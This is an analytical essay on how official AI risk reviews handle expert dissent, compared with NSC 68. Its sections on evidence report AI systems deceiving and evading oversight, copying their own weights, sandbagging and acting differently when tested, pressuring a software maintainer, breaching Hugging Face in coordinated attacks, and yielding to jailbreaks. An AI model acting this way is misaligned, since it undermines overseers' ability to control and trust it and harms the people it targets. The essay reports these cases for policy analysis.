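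The table below compares seven reviews on the same questions. Two are editions of the International AI Safety Report, a survey the British government commissioned after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test individual models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires classified assessments of what models can do in cyberattacks. The other two are policy papers from 2024. The company Gladstone AI wrote one for the State Department. In the other, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

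| Review | Who commissioned it | Who wrote it | Experts asked | Disagreement | Uncertainty | Meant to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | UK government, after the Bletchley summit | Independent writers under a chair | 96 contributors, including nominees of 30 countries | Acknowledged in general terms | Stated | No particular policy |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 | Over 100, with no US nominee listed | Described, with research cited for each side | Stated, with a list of evidence gaps | No particular policy |
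| UK AI Security Institute tests | UK government | Institute staff | Mainly its own testers | No formal place for it | Stated as limits of the tests | No particular rule |
| CAISI tests of Chinese models | US government | CAISI staff | Mainly its own testers | No formal place for it | Less visible in the headlines | Advice to users and policymakers |
| Assessments under Order 14409 | President Trump | NSA and other agencies | Officials named in the order | Not required, and secret if recorded | Unknown | Early government access to some models |
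| Gladstone AI report, 2024 | State Department | A private company | Over 200 people | Most interviewees unnamed | Stated for some estimates | Licensing and limits on training |
| Review Commission recommendation, 2024 | Congress | Twelve commissioners and their staff | Hearing witnesses | Unanimous approval | Not stated in the recommendation | A federal program to build advanced AI |

### The rules of the International AI Safety Report

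The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. The government's own AI institute hosts the secretariat until the report has a permanent international host, according to the UK government (2025).

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes its procedure for handling disagreement. Bengio appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and text. An Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments nominate, comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement, and if they can't, he decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

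These rules covered the interim report of May 2024 and the first full edition. While the second edition was being prepared, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the page introducing the rules, still included the promise that dissenting views could appear in the report.

The right to a footnote resembles the one in a National Intelligence Estimate and has a similar limit. Panel members have it because a government nominated them. The writers don't, and neither do the senior advisers, who include some of the field's best-known researchers. They are like an intelligence analyst whose agency chief agrees with the majority. According to the panel's membership page, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, members are also expected to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, which is an odd duty for someone who may want to dissent from them.

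Bengio, who settles the report's wording, has warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. Like Nitze, he holds a strong opinion on his report's most disputed subject. But he did not choose only contributors who share that opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given similar warnings, and Arvind Narayanan, a leading skeptic of them, are listed as senior advisers in both editions. Sayash Kapoor, who has argued with Narayanan that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly, was in the writing group both times. By contrast, Nitze's group heard NSC 68's critics but did not credit them or ask them to write anything.

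### How the report describes a dispute

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Neither that edition nor the 2026 edition lists an appendix for differing views in its table of contents. The 2026 edition mostly describes disagreements in the field instead of reporting who on the panel took which side.

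*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement among experts about loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible because they expect AI never to develop the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time. The report cites research for both positions and traces the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

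The review gives evidence on each of these three questions. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Another model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to a new server. But the review also found that agents still failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress, although the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A model with all the required abilities would still need a tendency to use them against people, and access to something important, such as a power grid or a cloud computing account.

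NSC 68 largely inferred intention from capability, but Bengio and colleagues treat the tendency to misuse an ability as a separate condition that needs its own evidence. Like Nitze, who gave Truman no probability, they do not estimate how likely the threat is, in their case loss of control. A president reading their assessment would still learn that the experts disagree and why.

The AI report describes what "some" experts and "others" believe, but not how many are on each side or which of them know the subject best. The CIA's public paper on Iraq used "some" in the same way. The AI report is more open because anyone can look up the works it cites, though few ministers will. Its writers took up feedback "where appropriate" from reviewers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as independent researchers, but the report doesn't show which comments they rejected.

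The 2026 report concludes that there is "a high degree of convergence" on its core findings. One of these is that current methods for managing the risks are improving but insufficient. That judgment depends partly on how much risk a person will accept, unlike the finding that AI has become more capable. Someone who thinks loss of control is implausible could accept the results of every experiment in the report and still disagree that current methods are insufficient.

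The report also goes out of date quickly. Writing for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for its new model o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had believed AI would not pass so soon. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the risk assessments were written. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so its account of what agents can't do needs similar caution.

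### The American withdrawal

Thirty countries had nominees on the panel for the 2025 edition, including the United States, which nominated Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. The July 2025 membership list still included an American, a lawyer from the same department. The 2026 edition lists the other twenty-nine countries but not the United States. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version.

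American officials gave no public reason for withdrawing from the document. They may have objected to particular findings, or the administration may have been avoiding international commitments in general, as it did when it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. Withdrawing is a stronger protest than a footnote, but it gives other governments no specific objection to evaluate. A footnote would have told readers more, because it could have identified the passage that American officials disputed and what they would have written instead.

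The other countries' support shouldn't be overstated either. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the governments behind it. A government commits itself to much less by nominating a panel member than Johnson and the Joint Chiefs did by signing NSC 68.

### Tests of single models

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. Its staff set a model a series of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and count how many it completes. In 2025 they tested abilities a model would need to copy itself without help. According to Bengio and colleagues, the two models shown in their chart did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other steps. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, drew on tests of more than thirty models. On average, models were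 completing about half of the institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

A dissenting footnote would be of limited use in a test report like this. The best way to challenge a score is to rerun the test, and an outsider needs the model, the tasks and the settings to do that. Supplying them helps skeptics more than noting that one evaluator disagreed. Broader claims, such as that the score makes the model dangerous, are matters of judgment, and a recorded dissent would help readers assess them.

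CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published several evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the first, from September 2025. CAISI concluded that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In one security test using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

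Later evaluations gave a more mixed picture:

- CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was weaker than leading American models at cyber and software tasks but better than earlier open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.
- In the spring of 2026, CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports that the gap came from an aggregate measure. In other words, the model did about as well as the best American models had done eight months earlier.
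- In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested another Moonshot model together. They published the results as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) while the company was still preparing to release the weights.

A figure like "eight months" depends on which tests the evaluators chose and how they combined them. Another group could weight the same results differently and get six months or ten without making a mistake. Schaub raised the same problem about the military balance in 1950. He could not test the Soviet army himself, but outsiders today can download an open-weight model and run their own tests.

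Announcements of these evaluations were sometimes less cautious than the evaluations themselves. When the first DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's staff had made a narrower finding about how particular models performed on particular tasks.

The public knows less about how the government tests American models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST examine major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies. Readers of the published evaluations may therefore have much more official information about a Chinese model's faults than about the same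 faults in an American one.

All such tests also share a technical problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognize when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A low score may mean that a model can't do a task, or only that it didn't do it in that test. Competent evaluators could disagree about which is true, and a single published percentage would not show their disagreement.

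### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Most of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, concerns computer security. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the defenses of military and civilian systems, and directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It also directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

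Section 3, which covers assessments of frontier AI, required officials to develop "a classified benchmarking process" by 1 August 2026 to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks, decides whether a model has passed the threshold. The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.

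The same section calls for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed a broader version, reportedly after technology executives objected.

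The order does not provide for dissent. If the head of CISA told the NSA director that the threshold was too high, the director could consider the point and reject it without giving written reasons. The order gives outside experts no right to review the decision and companies no right to appeal it. Agencies may still record disagreements in their own papers, since the order does not forbid it. The NSA is also an intelligence agency, so Directive 203 would apply if it wrote up its findings as intelligence analysis. But a decision that a model has passed a threshold may instead be a signed test result.

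The process is classified, so people outside it can't know which tests the officials chose, where they set the threshold, how large a margin of error they allowed or whether any agency objected. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn more than the public does. NSC 68 remained secret for twenty-five years, during which nobody outside the government could check what its drafters had included.

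Some of this secrecy is justified. If test questions leak, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, making the scores meaningless. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could also help criminals. But these reasons apply less well to a one-line statement that one of the consulted agencies disagreed.

A single decision also carries lower stakes than NSC 68 did. Under the order, a wrongly designated model might reach trusted partners a month late, and only if its developer had agreed to take part. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is more worried about models that the process misses, which could happen if a major developer declines to participate, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. CRS also notes that the order provides no new money and doesn't itself define "covered frontier model."

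Hersman (2026) recounts in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to take down its model Mythos 5 and a safeguarded version called Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak that did not work generally. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman argues that both sides were making up the rules as they went because they had no "shared factual basis". A published assessment, even a heavily edited one, would have let others judge whether the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said.

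### The two policy papers of 2024

In late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department commissioned a report from Gladstone AI, a small company that advises on AI risk. The company's staff spoke to more than two hundred people, including government officials and employees of the leading AI developers. They published the report, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024, and warned that in the worst case advanced AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species" if people used it as a weapon or lost control of it.

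The report included private estimates from technical staff at AI companies of the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects in 2024. The estimates ranged from 4 to 20 percent, and the report described them as informal and probably biased. Anonymity made it easier for employees to criticize their employers, but it also prevented readers from judging how much each person knew. No such incident happened in 2024, but there was an 80 percent chance of that outcome even if the highest estimate was right.

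Based on this assessment, the company recommended that Congress create a new agency, make it illegal to train models above a certain amount of computing power, and require government permission for models somewhat below that limit. Gregory Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limit on training. The State Department confirmed that it had commissioned the work but said that the report did not represent the government's views. Congress did not pass the proposals, and in Section 3 of his order, Trump moved in the opposite direction by refusing to authorize mandatory licenses.

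The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its first recommendation in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. It called for long-term government contracts for leading AI and data center companies, and the Defense Department's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed.

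The recommendation rested on the belief that the United States was in a race. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found little evidence for this in the report. China's heavy investment in AI did not by itself show that its government had a crash program to build AGI, just as a large Soviet army did not prove that Stalin planned to conquer the world. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American Manhattan Project could provoke China into sabotaging it or starting a competing project.

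All twelve commissioners approved the 2024 annual report, and none published a minority view questioning the AI race. The procedure allowed minority views, and earlier commissioners had sometimes disagreed in print, as William Reinsch did in a dissent from the first report in 2002.

Congress did not create the program in the year after the recommendation. Its fiscal 2026 defense bill instead required the Pentagon to form a committee to study AGI and similar technology. In November 2025 Trump compared a new federal program, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research, not to build AGI before China does.

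### Which review is most like NSC 68?

The Commission's recommendation is the closest match to NSC 68. Both called for a large national effort against a rival power, treated the rival's aims as largely settled and gave no total cost. The recommendation also had unanimous approval, which Nitze had considered one of NSC 68's strengths.

The AGI recommendation still differs greatly from NSC 68. It is public and only a few lines long, and the commissioners who made it were advisers who would not have to carry it out. Nitze's group wrote a long argument at the president's request, and two cabinet secretaries signed it. These differences partly explain why NSC 68 became policy and the AGI program did not.

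The Gladstone report is closer to NSC 68 in form, since it describes the danger in severe terms and then lays out a detailed plan of action. But Gladstone wanted the government to restrain American developers, while Nitze wanted it to mobilize American resources. The State Department also disowned the Gladstone report, so it could hardly use it to settle an argument with the Pentagon.

A closer equivalent to NSC 68 may exist in secret. Three days after the order on AI security, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the memorandum gives instructions without arguing for them. Officials may have first written papers weighing the dangers and benefits, as the Policy Planning Staff once did. Outsiders can't tell whether such papers exist or anyone dissented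 from them.

### Proposals for a standing body

Several proposals would make the government's handling of AI threats less ad hoc. In July 2026, Hersman argued for an AI threat fusion center, an office where government and companies would combine what they know. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a similar federal fusion point for information about AI risks. The Center for a New American Security wants the government to share more information with the AI industry.

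These proposals mainly aim to get secret information to the people who need it. An AI company may know that its model can help with virology but not which hostile groups are trying to obtain a virus, and an intelligence agency may know the reverse. Sharing this information would fill a real gap, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone records a disagreement. The review group that wrote NSC 68 combined knowledge from two departments, and the document still lacked a recorded dissent.

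In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed a check on the NSA. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Liu would bring in federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already work on secret projects and do not depend on money from AI developers.

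This would provide a second opinion without making the tests public. The agencies would still make the final decision, so its value would depend on what happened when an assessor disagreed. A finding that had to accompany the NSA's decision to the White House would work much like a footnote, but one that went only to the NSA could disappear as easily as Thorp's memorandum on the Soviet economy. The centers also rely on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and this might discourage them from disagreeing often.

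The most explicit provision for dissent is in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025), which suggested that the planned UN scientific panel print dissenting opinions as notes in its reports. The same proposal would let an Advisory Council change a report's wording, by a two-thirds vote on each amendment, to win political support. Such a vote could remove a finding that most of the scientists accepted, and that finding might then appear only in a dissenting note.

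The UN has since created the panel, but governments could not agree on detailed rules for it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the founding document did not specify how the panel would decide its procedures and working methods, so it guaranteed no right to record a dissent. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the panel has forty members and produced its first report in time for a UN meeting in Geneva in 2026. Its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. If the panel and the International AI Safety Report agree, their agreement will be somewhat weaker evidence than if different people had led them.

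## Do AI reviews face the same pressure as the drafters of NSC 68?

A right to record dissent does little good if potential dissenters have reasons to keep quiet, or if others have reasons to exclude them. In 1950 the NSC 68 review group soon agreed that the country needed a much larger military budget. The pressure to play down the danger came from Truman's spending ceiling, which was defended by officials outside the group. Reviewers of frontier AI work for many different bodies, and the people with power over them often want opposite answers.

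Almost everyone who comments on AI has something to gain from a particular answer, so motives are easy to find and prove little. Showing that a motive influenced an assessment is harder, because it requires evidence that somebody changed a finding, withheld it, or announced it with more confidence than the work justified.

### Pressures toward alarm

Rivalry with China is the pressure most like the one in 1950. According to The Cipher Brief, American intelligence officials used their annual threat assessment in March 2026 to call China the most capable competitor in AI and warn that it aimed to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. Agencies that describe a strong rival can expect attention, but nothing suggests that this shaped the judgment. The Chinese government had announced a similar goal in 2017, so the analysts had better evidence of their rival's aims than Nitze had of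 Stalin's. Rivalry had a more visible effect in 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made broader claims about DeepSeek's models than his department's tests supported. In that case, rivalry influenced how the government presented the assessment, but not the test results.

A security agency may also hope to get more money by raising alarm about a danger. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had strong reason to try this in 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and that Trump proposed to cut its budget by as much as $707 million. It also had no access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In June, Senator Mark Warner argued in *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026) that the cuts left the country exposed to attackers with AI tools. There is no sign that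 CISA exaggerated anything, and the administration was still proposing the cuts. The armed services of 1950 had a much better chance of getting money this way.

AI companies can gain customers and investors by seeming to have built something formidable, so a skeptic could reasonably have called it marketing when Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners in April 2026. But documents reviewed in *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) show the model finding flaws in Microsoft's products faster than the company could fix them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the White House chief of staff was receptive to this concern. Anthropic's warnings probably did influence officials, but since the ability was real,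 this doesn't show that the company misled them.

Advocates who want the government to act on AI have a reason to stress the worst possibilities, and they include people who otherwise agree on little. In September 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the left-wing senator and Trump's former strategist both thought unchecked AI dangerous and Washington too slow to restrain it. One party's interests can't easily explain such an alliance. But neither man writes official reviews, so the example shows only that advocates have this motive, not that it affects the reviews.

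### NSC 68 as a model for AI policy

Some people want an official paper on AI that resembles NSC 68. The Special Competitive Studies Project is a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded to strengthen the United States in technological competition. In its preface, the group's *Vision for Competitiveness* describes its strategy as "inspired by the purpose, clarity, and structure of NSC-68". It also quotes Acheson's remark about bludgeoning "top government" as a plain description of what NSC 68 was for.

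The preface also says that American policymakers before NSC 68 "lacked a coherent strategic vision", because some wanted détente and others wanted containment or confrontation. On this reading, disagreement among officials was the problem that NSC 68 solved. The preface doesn't mention the Soviet specialists' objections or the Korean War, which influenced the size of the build-up more than NSC 68 did.

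A strategy does need priorities, and NSC 68 had them. But it was clear partly because its drafters gave a single bomb figure for 1954 instead of a range and left out the cost. Anyone who uses it as a model for AI has to decide whether to copy those choices too. Mark Montgomery, who recommended NSC 68 as a guide to dealing with China and Russia, did not address that problem either. Both are private papers that show what some influential people want from a government strategy, but they are not evidence that an official review of AI has followed their advice.

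### Pressures toward reassurance

Technology companies generally want fewer rules, and they seem to have got some of what they wanted in 2026. Trump postponed a broader version of his June order on testing AI models, reportedly after executives objected. At a hearing the day after the signing, Bessent denied that the White House had scaled the order back. According to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), he told Warner that the order struck a very good balance between innovation and safety. If the reports are right, lobbying weakened a policy without changing anyone's finding about what models can do. However, a voluntary scheme will produce fewer findings if companies stay out.

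The influence of the wish to win a race is easier to see. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for military AI. According to The Cipher Brief, it held that speed wins and that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. This official judgment about danger depends on the belief that the United States is in a race. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the Pentagon's safety engineers disagreed with it.

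Khlaaf and West (2025) had already criticized this kind of reasoning in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations use a supposed arms race with China, and speculation about human extinction, to justify weaker standards for military AI than engineers apply to other dangerous systems. If they are right, alarm about one danger can make people complacent about another. NSC 68 did not have this problem, because a reader who became more afraid of Moscow would want more of the forces it recommended.

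Investors have a lot to lose from a frightening review. In June 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal proposed that a Treasury research office collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI. Their announcement, the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026), refers to "multi-trillion dollar AI buildouts" that companies financed partly with "shadowy forms of debt". A government finding that a leading model was too dangerous to release could be very expensive for the lenders, which gives them a motive to influence reviews but doesn't show that they have done so.

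The best evidence of influence concerns CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Several officials in the administration opposed new regulation. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the center, but then gave the post to Chris Fall. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk repeats The Washington Post's account that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic.

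Fall resigned in July. According to Axios, the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. By November, the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its staff had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

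Whatever the reason for the silence, outsiders can no longer read what the government's testers find. That is influence over the assessments, or at least over who sees them. But there is no evidence that anyone altered a result, and the White House may have wanted early warning of alarming findings as much as control over them. The governing party was not united either. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had argued in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) that more research by the center would help American developers compete.

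A reassuring official can also be right. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, major banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had to stop flights, and many people suspected a cyberattack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, declined to adopt that worst-case reading. He told a House hearing on 18 November that, "based on what we know today", these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes, according to Gooding (2026), in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*. The administration had an obvious interest in calming people. But *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, by Starks (2026), reports that lawmakers as well as officials came to believe that companies had caused the trouble by rushing to repair flaws that AI had found.

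### Senator Warner and the classified systems

Warner's best-known statement about Mythos lost its qualifications, though nobody set out to remove them. As vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, he receives briefings that the public does not. On 11 June 2026 he told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), he said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

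The hearing was a poor place to check the claim. The Banking Committee held it to discuss innovation, affordability and "American Dominance". The hearing's official page, *AI and the American Dream* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), lists four witnesses, one from a technology trade association and three from policy institutes. Three days earlier, Warren had complained in a letter to the chairman (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that key witnesses, including administration officials, would be missing. None of the witnesses could explain what Rudd had meant. One of them, Sarah Myers West, had co-written the 2025 paper criticizing unsupported claims about AI, but she had no way to check a classified test.

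Warner made the remark while arguing that the government should test advanced models before their release. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* recounts how the remark then spread well beyond that context.

| Version | What it says | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Warner, 11 June | The model broke into almost all classified systems in hours | The conditions of the test, and what help the testers had |
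| The Economist, later in June | The same quotation, as a sign of the model's power | The writer's own view that nobody should take it literally |
| Social media, 20–21 June | "NSA confirms a breach" | That this was an authorized exercise, and that the NSA had confirmed nothing |
| Anonymous official, 23 June | The model identified certain flaws within hours | How many systems, and how serious the flaws were |

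The most important detail lost is the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. The official in the last row told the Associated Press that Mythos had not necessarily been able to exploit the flaws in that time, according to the copy of the story on radio station WGAU's site. The conditions behind the result were also lost. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and that he should have added caveats.

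Joshi also reported that an American official thought Warner had misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The official may be right, but this correction is no better documented than Warner's claim. Rudd has not given his own version publicly, the NSA declined to comment, and the officials who contradicted Warner did so anonymously. Those officials may have wanted to avoid admitting that secret networks were weak. But the administration had just imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and a frightening story would have helped to justify the controls.

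More than a hundred security experts and executives also thought the government was exaggerating the danger from Mythos in particular. In a letter asking the government to lift the controls, they called Anthropic's models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many signatories used AI models in their own security work, so they had an interest in keeping access. Even if they were right, the danger could still be large. If several other models can do the same things, banning one achieves little, and attackers have more tools.

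Warner also had a motive, as International Business Times' *Sen. Mark Warner to Unveil His Most Ambitious AI Plan* (2026) describes AI regulation as a central part of his re-election campaign. But little suggests that his remark influenced an official decision. The government ordered the export controls the following day, but Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had first threatened them a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* adds a more immediate cause, a warning from Amazon's chief executive, whose researchers had got a model of this type to describe restricted attack methods.

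Warner did not repeat the claim when he introduced his bill for mandatory testing on 21 July. In the prepared text, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), he said only that advanced models can help people find vulnerabilities and automate attacks. Leaving out the claim did not weaken his case for testing.

People could also correct the Warner story sooner than NSC 68. Two of the main qualifications to the story were public within twelve days, while the CIA's lower figure for the 1954 bomb stockpile, which NSC 68 omitted, stayed secret for decades. Those qualifications probably reached fewer people than the original claim, but any senator could have found them before voting on the bill.

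### How the two situations compare

NSC 68 concerned one government, and its argument depended on what a few men in the Kremlin wanted. AI reviewers have to assess several largely unrelated dangers. A criminal may use a model to attack a hospital's computers, a model may act against its operator's instructions, and an army may come to rely on a system that fails in battle. The November outages added another danger, the harm done by hurried software repairs. "There isn't one AI threat, there's a whole portfolio," Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told The Cipher Brief, although her own list covered only what foreign adversaries might do.

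An expert may rate one of these dangers higher than an official review does and another lower. A president would learn almost nothing from a footnote recording only that somebody disagrees about "the threat from AI." The footnote would have to name the danger, and preferably the piece of evidence in dispute.

Kennan, Thompson and Bohlen all worked for the State Department, and their memoranda were secret. The people who know most about frontier AI are spread over companies, universities and research institutes, and many of them publish. No group of drafters could keep all of these experts' views secret, but a government can more easily restrict their access to the models. The export controls of June 2026 cut off Britain's AI Security Institute from Mythos, according to Straight Arrow, and Defense One found that some NSA analysts had lost access as well. A security measure thus left some of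 the government's own experts less able to judge the danger. Company researchers have the best access, but many of them have a financial stake in what a review concludes, which Kennan and Bohlen did not.

Evaluators can do something like rerunning a model's decisions under different conditions, which nobody in 1950 could do with Stalin's. In a test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how its staff replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior may be partly a reaction to the test.

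This is much better evidence about how a system tends to act than anything Nitze's group had about Moscow, but competent people can still interpret it in two ways. The NSA's tests are classified, so their readers are closer to the position of NSC 68's readers in 1950, who had to trust the people who had seen the evidence.

AI reviewers also have incidents to study, whereas nothing like the attack NSC 68 warned of had happened when Truman received it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August 2026 report by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their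 main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluators would score them.

People who fear a loss of control can cite the scale of the coordination, while skeptics can cite the modest aim. Both sides of the debate over NSC 68 used the invasion of South Korea in much the same way. The incident does show that such behavior is not limited to artificial settings with nothing real at stake, because Hugging Face was not part of the exercise.

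### Who is the dissenter now?

The Soviet specialists mostly found NSC 68 too alarming or too expensive. In 2026, officials may just as well be ignoring alarmed experts as calm ones, and a reader who knows the NSC 68 story may look only for the calm ones. Huamani reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the government to regulate AI as it does aircraft, cars and drugs, which he called "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". The administration had just announced a voluntary scheme.

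The case for more worry than official reviews express starts with what the developers' own researchers believe. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judges current models to be low-risk. A minister who read only the International AI Safety Report would not learn of this estimate.

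Khlaaf and West describe a standard from nuclear engineering that shows how much this matters. Chauncey Starr, who helped found modern risk analysis, suggested that nuclear power should expose people to at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction in ten years comes to roughly 1 percent a year for everyone alive, a hundred times Starr's limit. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the limit. Company researchers also see new models before outside reviewers do, and a model that detects that it is being tested may look safer than it is.

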